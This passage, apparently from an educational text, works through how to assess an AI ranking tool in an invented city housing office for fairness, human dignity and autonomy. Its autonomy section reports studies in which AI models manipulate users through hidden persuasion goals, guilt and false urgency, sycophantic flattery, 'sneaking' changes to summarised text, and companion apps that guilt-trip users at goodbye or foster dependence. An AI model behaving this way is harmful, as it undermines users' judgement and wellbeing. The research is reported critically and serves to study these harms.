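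Fairness metrics have the same difficulty. Many of them compare error rates, but somebody must first decide which errors matter most. Orwat and colleagues point out that doctors usually worry more about missing a disease, while criminal courts should worry more about convicting an innocent person. In the housing office, one kind of error moves a less urgent household up the list and the other leaves an urgent household waiting. The city can't work out from the number of errors alone how many of the first kind it should accept to avoid one of the second.

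Thresholds are harder still to set, because research can find out why a model discriminates but cannot establish how much discrimination is acceptable. For a workplace chemical, by contrast, science can often establish the dose at which people fall ill. Accepting the violation of a right for a certain percentage of people means treating them as having less than equal worth, but a numerical scale may give the impression that a right can be violated a little. An established metric can also change what people take the value to be, and they may overlook whatever it leaves out.

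The AI Act leaves much of this choice to private bodies. A system that follows the harmonised standards is presumed to comply, so the standards bodies' interpretations are very influential. Orwat and colleagues object that these bodies do not represent society, that participating groups have very unequal resources, and that the bodies have little experience with fundamental rights. Where the standards leave a question open, providers and deployers decide it, for example by choosing the error rate that affected people must bear. They have a financial interest in the answer and are unlikely to conclude that they should not use AI at all.

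The experts whom Hauschke and Hildebrandt list for the VDE specification came from BASF, Siemens, SAP, TÜV Süd, several universities and the think tank iRights.Lab, among others, and Bosch was one of the initiators. The list contains no trade union, consumer association or organisation of people assessed by AI systems, and the VDE's rules did not require all potential stakeholders to participate. The specification leaves the most political choice, where to set minimum levels, to its users.

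Several replies are possible, but each helps only partly. Defenders of VCIO can say that it was never meant to hide these choices, since its inventors insist on negotiation at every level. If the office records why it chose an indicator or a threshold, a critic can challenge that choice, but the record doesn't give the critic power to change it. Consultation may give critics that power if it happens early enough, but the law requires little consultation.

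Case law has more authority. Decades of judgments have made fundamental rights more concrete, and Orwat and colleagues recommend drawing on them. In a Finnish case about automated credit decisions, for example, the national discrimination tribunal found that statistics about other people were an inadequate basis for judging one person's creditworthiness. A housing office could directly adopt the criterion that no household should get a low rank merely because similar households were usually not urgent. But courts can rule only when someone brings a case, judgments can take years, and a judgment about credit may not fully apply to housing.

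Public bodies could also set the standards. Where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, the European Commission can adopt "common specifications". This would take the decision away from private bodies, though its value would depend largely on how openly the Commission acted. A single rule for all sectors would also create a new problem, because fairness may mean something different in hiring than in an emergency queue.

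Orwat and colleagues are right about who should make the most important choices, but the housing office does need criteria. Without a written definition of "in time", caseworkers would still decide every day how long a family can wait, and no one outside the office could see how. The office should write its definition down, follow any relevant law, and have the city council approve the thresholds that matter most.

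### When the indicator measures paperwork

Even a well-chosen criterion fails if the indicator measures only what the organisation has written or set up. The AI Ethics Impact Group has an indicator close to the housing case: "Can anyone initiate an assessment of bias and processing of a complaint?" An unconditional yes gets the top grade, and the next grade is for requiring complainants to prove they are personally affected. An office with an open complaints form would get the top grade even if it had never changed a rank because of a complaint.

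Many of the group's indicators are of this kind, which is useful because an assessor can check them before anyone has used the application. However, they are only necessary conditions. An office is unlikely to correct mistakes reliably without a complaints procedure, but having one doesn't prove that it does.

People can make the same mistake with certificates, on a larger scale. Companies can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the standard is not a technical specification for individual systems, and that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. A vendor could hold the certificate and still sell the city a model that misreads applications in simple German. More generally, *AI Certification* says that certification criteria need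 careful wording to keep the means they prescribe connected to the ends.

An assessor can find most paperwork indicators by imagining that things have got much worse for the people affected and checking which grades would stay the same. For example, if corrections took three weeks longer, the grade for correction time would fall, but the grade for having a complaints form would not change.

### A chain for the housing tool

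For the invented city, the chain could start from responsibility, because an office that is responsible for its rankings has to correct the wrong ones. The deadline in the table is the day the household can no longer safely stay where it is. If that day has already come, the deadline is the day of the request.

| Level | What the office writes |
|---|---|
| Value | Responsibility |
| Criterion | An applicant can have a wrong ranking corrected in time |
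| Indicator | Do justified requests change the list before the household's deadline? |
| Observable | For each request: when it arrived, when the list changed, the deadline, and where the household stayed in the meantime |
| Grade A | Every change came before the deadline |
| Grade B | Some changes came late, but the office had given each of those households a safe place to stay |
| Grade C | A late change left at least one household without a safe place to stay |
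| Grade D | The office did not record enough for anyone to tell |

A missing record gets the worst grade because the office could otherwise improve a C by no longer writing down the times.

Without the word "safely", the deadline could easily be misread as the day a household loses its accommodation. A woman living with a violent partner would then have no deadline, and the office could take weeks over her request and still earn an A. Someone at a women's shelter would probably notice this problem at once.

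The office could get an A by rejecting every difficult request as not "justified", so someone who did not make the original decision should reread a sample of the rejected requests.

The criterion needs at least two more indicators. One is whether applicants know that they can ask for a correction. The office should check this by asking a sample of them, because counting the letters it has sent would again measure only paperwork. The other is whether the caseworker who receives a request can change the household's rank, which the office can check in the log of changed ranks. If either indicator fails, the criterion should fail too, however fast the office handles requests.

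The city must then choose a minimum level. Under the MISSION KI rule it would need an A, because the protection need is high. A B is arguably enough, since a family in a safe temporary flat has escaped the worst harm, but parents whose children had to change schools twice may disagree. The city should ask former applicants whether a B is enough before it sets the level.

These grades cover only applicants who request a correction, and some of the worst-placed applicants never will. The office should have an experienced caseworker regularly reread a random sample of low-ranked files without seeing the model's reasons. If she finds many urgent households in the sample and hardly any had requested a correction, the criterion is not met, even if every recorded request was graded A.

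## Judging effects on human dignity

Neither the Fraunhofer catalogue nor the MISSION KI standard treats dignity as a separate dimension, so the housing office has to work out what would violate it. Philosophers and courts have given at least four answers. They are easiest to compare when the decision is correct, because then only the treatment of the person is in question. Suppose the city dropped the caseworker and let the model decide alone. A woman applies, the model correctly finds that her case is not urgent, and the office tells her to wait without anyone having spoken to her or read what she wrote.

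### Four readings of dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat humanity, in themselves or in anyone else, merely as a means, but always also as an end. A tenant who hires a plumber to fix a leak uses the plumber as a means, but not merely as a means, because the plumber has agreed to the work. On this reading, the unheard woman probably has no complaint about her dignity, because the office ranks her in order to house people in need, which is why she applied. Applicants would have such a complaint if the city deliberately delayed them to collect data on what happens to households that wait.

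The German jurist Günter Dürig turned Kant's idea into a legal test in the 1950s, and the Federal Constitutional Court adopted it. Under this "object formula", the state violates dignity when it treats a person as a mere object. In a 1959 decision on the right to be heard in court, the judges held that a person should be able to speak before a decision about her rights, so that she can influence the result. Although that decision concerned courts, the same reasoning gives the woman a strong complaint against the housing office, even though hearing her would have changed nothing.

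The Court later narrowed the formula in a 1970 judgment on wiretapping. It noted that people are quite often objects of the law, and asked whether the treatment expresses contempt for a person's worth. A tax office that calculates a bill from a form shows no such contempt. Orwat and colleagues see more danger in automation, because a model sorts people into ready-made categories and a fully automated procedure tends to consider nothing else about them. They concede that human officials also reduce people to numbers.

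The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron understands dignity as equal status, arguing in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) that the word once referred to the high rank of a few and that modern law gives that rank to everyone. A person of rank speaks for herself and expects an answer. On this reading, it matters whether the city treats other people the same way. If a property developer gets a meeting about a building permit while a homeless woman gets only a score, the city is treating her as someone of lower rank, even if the score is accurate.

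The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit considers humiliation the central wrong. In *The Decent Society* (1996), he defines it as anything that gives a person a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured. A correct and polite letter hardly meets this definition, but having to describe a partner's violence aloud in a full waiting room does, even if a kind and attentive caseworker makes the decision.

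The four readings therefore disagree about the unheard woman, and choosing one in advance largely decides the verdict. The office can instead check for each kind of violation separately. It would have to do so anyway, because giving applicants a hearing doesn't address contemptuous notes in their files.

### What inviolability means for a risk scale

The German Basic Law of 1949, written after the crimes of the Nazi state, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable, and another article protects that principle from constitutional amendment. Article 1 of the EU Charter also declares dignity inviolable. The state may restrict most other rights if the restriction passes a proportionality test, but on the prevailing view it can never justify a violation of dignity that way.

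In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The passengers would probably have died anyway, and shooting down the plane might have saved many more people on the ground. The Court still held that the state would violate the passengers' dignity by using them as objects to save others. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), which is mainly about the status of AI systems, describes dignity as a "debate stopper" because someone who appeals to it rejects any defence of the treatment that rests only on its usefulness.

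That makes an ordinary severity scale misleading. If an assessor gives a violation of dignity two points out of five, readers will assume that a large enough benefit could outweigh it. The assessor should first decide, yes or no, whether the practice would violate someone's dignity when it works as intended. If it would, the city has to change it or give it up, whatever it saves. A scale is still useful for rating the likelihood of a violation through accident or misuse, and for rating harms that fall short of a violation, such as a cold or careless letter.

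Some legal theorists, including Robert Alexy, argue that courts weigh interests even when deciding whether something violates dignity. This is at least partly right, and an assessor's answer will also depend on the circumstances. But a yes-or-no question still requires the city to argue that the treatment is not degrading, rather than that degrading people is worth the money.

European data protection law once came close to such a rule for automated decisions. According to Orwat and colleagues, Article 22 of the GDPR was originally meant to protect people from becoming mere objects of an algorithm's assessment. Its exemptions have since turned it into a rule about the conditions under which organisations may automate. Orwat and colleagues suggest that lawmakers define in advance where automated decisions should be prohibited, particularly where the deployer cannot explain the criteria or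 where the decision concerns something essential to a decent life. Emergency housing is essential in this sense, so the imagined version without a caseworker would be an obvious candidate for prohibition.

### The objection that dignity is too vague

In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" in the *British Medical Journal*. She argued that appeals to it either restate respect for persons and their autonomy or are slogans that add nothing. Both her critics and her supporters can cite court rulings on dignity. In 1995 France's highest administrative court allowed a town to ban "dwarf-throwing" in the name of dignity, although the man being thrown had consented and wanted to keep his job. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice let Germany prohibit a laser game that simulated killing, even though other member states permitted it.

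One reply is that autonomy doesn't cover everything. If nurses mock a patient with advanced dementia who cannot understand them, they wrong him without overriding any choice of his. Another reply is that a vague concept can still have clear cases. Both replies are good, but they give an assessor little help. Orwat and colleagues, who take dignity seriously, find that nobody has yet specified it well enough to provide criteria for risk assessment. They list several open questions, including when humiliation is present and under what conditions a person would consent to a given treatment.

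The vagueness of "dignity" is a bigger problem for anyone grading how well an application respects it than for someone looking for particular wrongs. Lawmakers took the second approach in 2026.

### The ban on AI-made intimate images

The AI Act's December 2026 ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent followed a scandal over Grok, the AI assistant on X. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), users had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026.

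Without defining dignity, the ban in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexual activity. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so the ban covers a believable naked body in an absurd setting but not a cartoon.

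A provider breaks the rule in either of two cases:

- It intends the system to make such material.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose.

The ban fits the yes-or-no approach well, because no benefit to the user can justify making the image. But the duty to stop other people from making it is a matter of degree. The provider of a general image generator doesn't have to guarantee that nobody will ever misuse it. Its safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The housing office can divide its duties in the same way. It may never publish an applicant's account of abuse to speed up its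 work, and it must take reasonable precautions against a leak.

The maker of a fake image wrongs the woman in it by using her likeness for someone else's purposes and exposing her, which both Kant's reading and Margalit's can explain. She is wronged even if she never finds out, so her feelings cannot be what makes it wrong. The image is false, so it doesn't reveal a secret about her either. With her valid consent, the same image would fall outside the ban.

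However, the ban does not cover every harm to dignity. A cruel cartoon of a named housing applicant would humiliate her but fall outside the ban. Enforcement is also uneven. Euronews (2026) gives the maximum fine under the AI Act as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

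### Do people feel degraded by algorithmic decisions?

In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues ran three experiments on algorithmic decisions about matters such as loans and car insurance. Some participants complained of indignity, and one objected to "reducing a human being to a percentage", a phrase used in the paper's title. Every decision in the experiments was algorithmic, so the results couldn't show whether people would have felt better about being refused by a person.

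Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Medical AI and human dignity*. They recruited 743 adults in North America, removed 265 who failed attention checks, and asked the remaining 478 to imagine being patients in two or three short scenarios. A health professional or an AI app either diagnosed them or decided whether they would get a kidney or a ventilator. This produced 1,191 sets of ratings. The allocation cases are closest to emergency housing because both involve scarce goods. The table gives the average ratings for these cases on scales from 1 to 5.

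| Rating and outcome | Human decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation, patient gets the resource | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Dehumanisation, patient is refused | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Respectful treatment, patient gets the resource | 3.55 | 3.37 |
| Respectful treatment, patient is refused | 3.06 | 2.80 |

When the outcome was the same, participants rated the AI as more dehumanising than the human, by between half and three-quarters of a standard deviation. They rated getting a kidney or ventilator from an AI as more dehumanising than being refused one by a human. The second scale asked, among other things, whether the decision-maker had treated them with dignity. In the allocation cases, the difference between human and AI on this scale was not statistically significant, and getting the resource mattered more than who made the decision. In the diagnostic cases, however, participants rated the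 human as significantly more respectful.

People therefore do not always feel degraded when a machine decides. The dehumanisation scale includes the statement that the decision-maker "is treating me as if I were an object", and some people may agree with it because they think software treats everything that way. In the written comments, one participant felt treated with dignity "because I got a good result", while another, refused by a human, complained of being treated "as a number in an equation".

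Perceived bias doesn't seem to explain why people find algorithmic evaluation disrespectful either. Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) compared workplace evaluations by algorithms with those by people. Algorithmic evaluation still felt more disrespectful after they controlled for how biased participants thought it was, but the effect on perceived bias disappeared when they controlled for disrespect. Even if a vendor proves that its model is unbiased, much of the resentment may therefore remain.

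There is little evidence that adding a person, the obvious remedy, would help. In *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions Over Perception of Trust*, Zinopoulos, Fahmi and colleagues (2025) gave 103 French-speaking participants 20 scenarios with either more or less human involvement. More involvement raised participants' sense of control but made no significant difference to how respected or dehumanised they felt. The study is weak evidence about the housing tool in either direction. Some of its analyses include only about 50 people, and one scenario involves using AI to design a logo for a pastry shop, which is very different from waiting for someone else's decision about a bed.

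It probably matters who the person is and what they do. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that the intervening person's profile affected how able and honest participants thought that person was, which in turn affected how fair they found the decision. A person at a screen can also make things worse. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), a qualitative study of software that suggests follow-up questions, participants worried that an interviewer who keeps glancing at the software seems not to be listening. One participant called questioning by AI "very impolite and disrespectful".

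*The illusion of empathy*, however, cites research in which people told health chatbots more than they would tell a person, because they were less afraid of stigma. An applicant who is ashamed of her debts might well prefer to type them into a form.

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK about AI in decisions on social benefits. Benefit recipients, who are the most likely to face such decisions, trusted AI less than other people did, and a right of appeal raised trust only slightly. Other people overestimated the recipients' trust, even when the researchers paid them for realistic estimates. The surveys measured trust, not felt dignity, but they are a good reason not to let councillors or software staff guess how applicants will feel.

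### What felt indignity proves

Whether people feel degraded doesn't prove whether someone has violated their dignity. The participants in Formosa's study rated their treatment partly by whether they got the ventilator, but even a fair procedure has to refuse some people, and they may feel degraded by the refusal. Other people may not feel degraded when they have been wronged. The woman in the fake image may not know about it, and a man whom public offices have dismissed for twenty years may no longer expect better treatment.

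Margalit's definition helps here because it requires a sound *reason* to feel humiliated. If applicants say the office treated them like numbers, the assessor should find out why they feel that way. Perhaps the letter quoted a score, or nobody had read the second page of the form. Sometimes she will find only disappointment. Distress is still a harm and belongs in the risk estimate, but it doesn't trigger the absolute prohibition by itself.

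### Three questions for the housing office

*Is the person heard?* In the city's actual design, the applicant writes her own account and a caseworker confirms the rank. The applicant is heard only if the caseworker reads that account and not just the reasons the model drafted, because otherwise no person has read it. The office should check its logs to see whether caseworkers open the applicant's text before they confirm, and should let applicants add or correct facts before a low rank delays them. Talking to every applicant also seems feasible. With about 40 applications per working day, ten-minute calls would take under seven hours a day, roughly one full-time job.

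*Does the office treat her as an individual?* A language model may do better here than a points formula, because it can consider circumstances that the form's designers didn't foresee. To test this, the office could take real files with the names removed, add one unusual and decisive fact to each, such as a host who is moving out on Friday, and see whether the rank changes. If it doesn't, the model is ranking her by her resemblance to other people. A caseworker who has time to notice such a fact and is free to move her up would partly make up for this.

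The risk of exposing or ridiculing an applicant lies mostly in the drafted reasons. A phrase such as "claims to have been beaten" or "chaotic lifestyle" can resurface in every later contact a woman has with the city. Former applicants should read a sample of these drafts as if they were about themselves, because they will notice contemptuous wording that staff have grown used to. The form should ask for details of violence only where the rank depends on them, and only people who need those details should see them.

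The office should ask its caseworkers the same questions. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI at work, warns that using AI to monitor or manage workers can dehumanise them by putting data ahead of their needs. A caseworker whose manager counts her confirmations per hour has some reason to feel like part of the machine, and will have less time to read what applicants wrote.

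On the facts known so far, the answer to the first question is "not reliably". Answering the second requires a test, and answering the third requires reading the drafts. The city could fix any problems in all three areas before launch. If the drafts are regularly contemptuous, it should switch off the drafting function at once, however much time it saves.

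## Judging effects on autonomy

Personal autonomy is the ability to decide what matters to oneself and to act on it. An office can reduce a woman's autonomy even while treating her courteously. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. An assessor can check four things based on these conditions.

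An applicant needs real options to be autonomous. Raz imagines a woman on a small island whom a wild animal hunts day and night. She constantly makes decisions, but all of them are about staying alive. Someone who has to find a bed for tonight is in a similar position, and waiting makes it worse, because the sister who said she could sleep on the floor may change her mind. The applicant must also be able to reason about her options, which takes information as well as intelligence. She won't consider correcting her file, for example, if she doesn't know she can.

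To be autonomous, a person should also act on reasons of her own. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who takes a drug but wishes he did not want it. His strongest desire moves him, but it isn't the one he wants to act on. The last check is for manipulation, because someone who has good options and thinks clearly can still act on false reasons that another person gave her.

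An application can also strengthen autonomy. In *Beyond Risk*, Fourie (2025) argues that AI regulation concentrates on risk and needs a complementary framework based on freedom, which he divides into capability and opportunity. In the housing office, a family that gets a room on Monday instead of Friday has more control over its week, and the assessor should record that gain.

Engineers also use "autonomy" to mean a machine's ability to operate without human intervention, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy" in this sense. This technical autonomy has little to do with a system's effect on people's autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner works alone for hours without taking any control over its owner's life. A chatbot that only responds to prompts has much less technical autonomy, but its user may come to consult it about every decision of her day.

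### Five kinds of influence

The definitions of the first four kinds of influence below largely follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. The tests are rules of thumb.

| Influence | How it works | Test | Example in the housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Someone offers relevant facts and sound reasons | Would she still agree after checking the reasons and learning why she got them? | A caseworker explains that a flat further out is free tomorrow |
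| Nudging | Someone arranges the options so that people tend to pick one | Can she see the other options and choose one with little effort? | The form lists the hostel first |
| Manipulation | Someone gets round her reasoning or weakens it | Would it stop working if she saw how it worked? | A message falsely claims that an offer expires in an hour |
| Coercion | Someone removes her options by force or threat | Would refusing cost her something she can't reasonably give up? | The office threatens to close her file unless she takes the hostel |
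| Dependence | With repeated use, she becomes unable or unwilling to manage without something | Could she still do what she needs to after a week without it? | She can't write to any public office without a chatbot |

Nudges are hard to distinguish from manipulation by whether people notice them, since a default often works because it goes unnoticed. The effort needed to avoid the default is a better guide. Listing the hostel first is a nudge if the flat is the second item on the form, but it is worse than a nudge if applicants have to open three pages and dismiss a warning to find the flat.

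Dependence differs from the other four because nobody has to intend it, and because it may be harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They have lost a skill but can still get where they want to go. An applicant who needs a chatbot to write to the office in German may likewise have gained more control than she lost. The assessor should therefore ask what the person can do with the tool as well as without it.

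Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms from manipulation. The process always harms a person because it undermines their ability to deliberate, while the outcome harms them only if they change their mind or behaviour and the change is bad for them. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A false deadline that hurries a family into a good flat might therefore be lawful, even though the office has wronged the family. The assessor should record both kinds of harm.

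### What real conversations show

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The researchers could rarely tell from a chat log what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion, passed moral judgement on someone's partner, or wrote messages that the user then seemed to send unchanged. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

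Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Rates also rose with the user's vulnerability. An average over all users would therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot affects people who are about to lose their homes.

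In a few conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". This kind of harm appeared in 0.018% of conversations, probably an underestimate because few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

The grading was rough. Claude's grade was within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader could confuse "mild" with "moderate" every time and still meet it, and the 8% figure depends on that boundary. The study also examined conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement declined over months. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, so others can repeat the analysis on other chatbots.

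### Testing models before people use them

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models with simulated requests, 500 for each of six behaviours:

- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

Another model graded each reply by deducting points from ten. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

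Some of the scoring is debatable. A model loses points if it makes an important decision for a user who has asked it to. Someone who has spent a year thinking about leaving her job and wants a blunt verdict might find it more disrespectful to be refused one. In the test for value manipulation, simulated users care more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money, and a model loses points for steering them towards money. A good friend might do the same. If the friend gave honest reasons, Akbulut and colleagues would presumably call it rational persuasion.

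Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people grade a sample of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, individual raters' agreement with the average of the other raters was only 0.32, while the AI grader's agreement with the human average was 0.58. The grader's result is reassuring, but the low agreement among raters means that people have quite different ideas of what supports someone's agency. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a target.

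*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models for "dark patterns", design tricks that influence people against their intentions. Its 660 prompts are meant to provoke six such patterns, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and posing as a friend to keep the user talking. The 14 models tested showed the targeted pattern 48% of the time on average. That figure is mostly of historical interest, because all of the models date from 2024 or earlier. It also doesn't show how often the patterns occur in ordinary use, because the prompts were written to provoke them.

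The test for "sneaking" is still useful to the housing office. Kran and colleagues use the term for cases where a model changes the meaning of a text that it should only summarise or rephrase. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%. The city's tool drafts reasons from what applicants write. If it changes "my host wants me out by Friday" to "currently staying with a friend", the applicant no longer speaks for herself in her own case. The former applicants who check the drafts for contemptuous wording could also compare them with the original accounts.

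### Experiments on persuasion

Benchmarks cannot show how a model's replies affect people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in one direction. Others read cards with one-sided information. In some conversations the model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency.

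In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such a technique when it had those instructions, and 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions influenced participants more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the other two fields, the instructions sometimes made a difference. Counting manipulative phrases therefore doesn't reliably predict whether people will change their minds. The experiments also can't distinguish people who yielded to pressure from people persuaded by a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a vendor's test abroad may be a poor guide to the effects on one city's applicants.

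Warning people about an AI's influence may not reduce it much. In an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one in five products in a shop was sponsored. When a chat assistant only listed these first, 26.8% of participants chose one, not significantly more than with an ordinary search page. When the assistant promoted them, 55.5% chose one despite a "Sponsored" label and a briefing beforehand, only slightly fewer than without the warning. This complicates the test of manipulation in the table. The label told participants that the assistant was promoting something but not how, so influence that persists despite a label isn't necessarily honest persuasion.

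Flattery can weaken users' judgement even when the chatbot has no hidden goal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science*, covering three experiments with 2,405 participants. They also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

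### Experiments on companionship

The best evidence on dependence is a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They created versions of a language model that behaved, to different degrees, like someone seeking a friendship, with humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

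In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet participants' sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also made participants want AI companionship more in future, but had no discernible benefit for their emotional or social health.

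Kirk and colleagues treat wanting an AI more while liking it less as a signal of dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, but they sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and random drift alone could put about a quarter of people in each group. Comparing versions of the AI gives better evidence. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, there was one more for every 11 people.

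A month is short, but longer studies have lacked random assignment. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier continued use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, mainly through less time with other people in person. But the follow-up survey measured all three at once, so some people may have turned to the chatbot because they were already alone.

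*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion. A habit alone is not enough to show lost autonomy. The paper also describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, for instance by making them feel guilty. Such tactics are manipulative even if the user still closes the app.

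### When people like what weakens them

People often prefer the behaviour that worries researchers. Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for disempowerment potential. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study that found some users of companion chatbots were "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but had more problematic use.

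If adults choose such an application and are happy with it, an assessor who objects may be acting paternalistically, overriding their choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him. Someone who consults a chatbot about everything may have tried deciding for himself and disliked the results. Many people also follow their doctor or priest without much thought, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not in itself disempowering. On this view, an assessor who records a loss of autonomy when a user makes a choice she would not make is replacing the user's values with her own.

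Mill offers one reply. He thought it right to seize a man who was about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for an honest opinion does not want flattery. Ratings from Claude's users fit this reading. Approval was above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret. High approval may mean only that people haven't noticed the problem. But this reply does not apply to someone who knows exactly what he is getting and still wants it.

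Another possible objection is that the product created the preference. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial wanted more AI companionship partly because they had already had some. But piano lessons also create a taste for playing the piano, so the objection works only if the new taste benefits the person little. In the trial it did seem to bring little benefit, though four weeks is too short to be sure.

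Effects on other people are a simpler reason to object. When a flattering chatbot makes a man less willing to apologise to his brother, the brother is worse off, though he never chose the chatbot. Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others.

The charge of paternalism is strongest against banning an application and much weaker against changing its defaults. If a provider stops tuning its chatbot for flattery, users who want praise can still ask for it. Before recommending anything stricter, an assessor should ask users what they think of the application after they have gone a few weeks without it and been told what it appears to do. If they still want it and can stop when they try to, she should not restrict their use unless it harms others.

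### What consent and opt-out prove

One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Consent shows only that someone preferred an option to her alternatives, so if those alternatives are terrible, her consent shows very little about the option itself.

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and the recitals say it isn't if a person cannot refuse without detriment. They add that consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority. The imbalance is clear when a woman who will have nowhere to sleep on Friday asks a city housing office for help. If she ticks a box agreeing to the office's use of a model, that may prove she saw the notice, but not that she approves of the model or that it does her no harm. The city needs another legal basis for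 using her data, such as a public task laid down in law.

The number of people who opt out is equally weak evidence. In 2003 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared organ donation across Europe. About 12% of Germans, who had to opt in, counted as donors, compared with more than 99% of Austrians, who had to opt out. Neighbouring countries with similar cultures are unlikely to differ that much in their views on donation. If only 1% of housing applicants refused the model, the rest might be content with it, but they might also have missed the notice or feared that refusing would look suspicious. The opt-out rate becomes useful evidence once the office has asked people whether they knew they could refuse and what they thought would happen if they did.

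### Can an applicant refuse the tool?

In the city's current design, the model ranks every application, so an applicant can avoid being ranked only by not applying, which isn't a real option for someone without a bed. Poretschkin and colleagues include a risk area on informing and empowering users, but in the housing office the user is the caseworker, so the assessor has to ask about the applicant separately.

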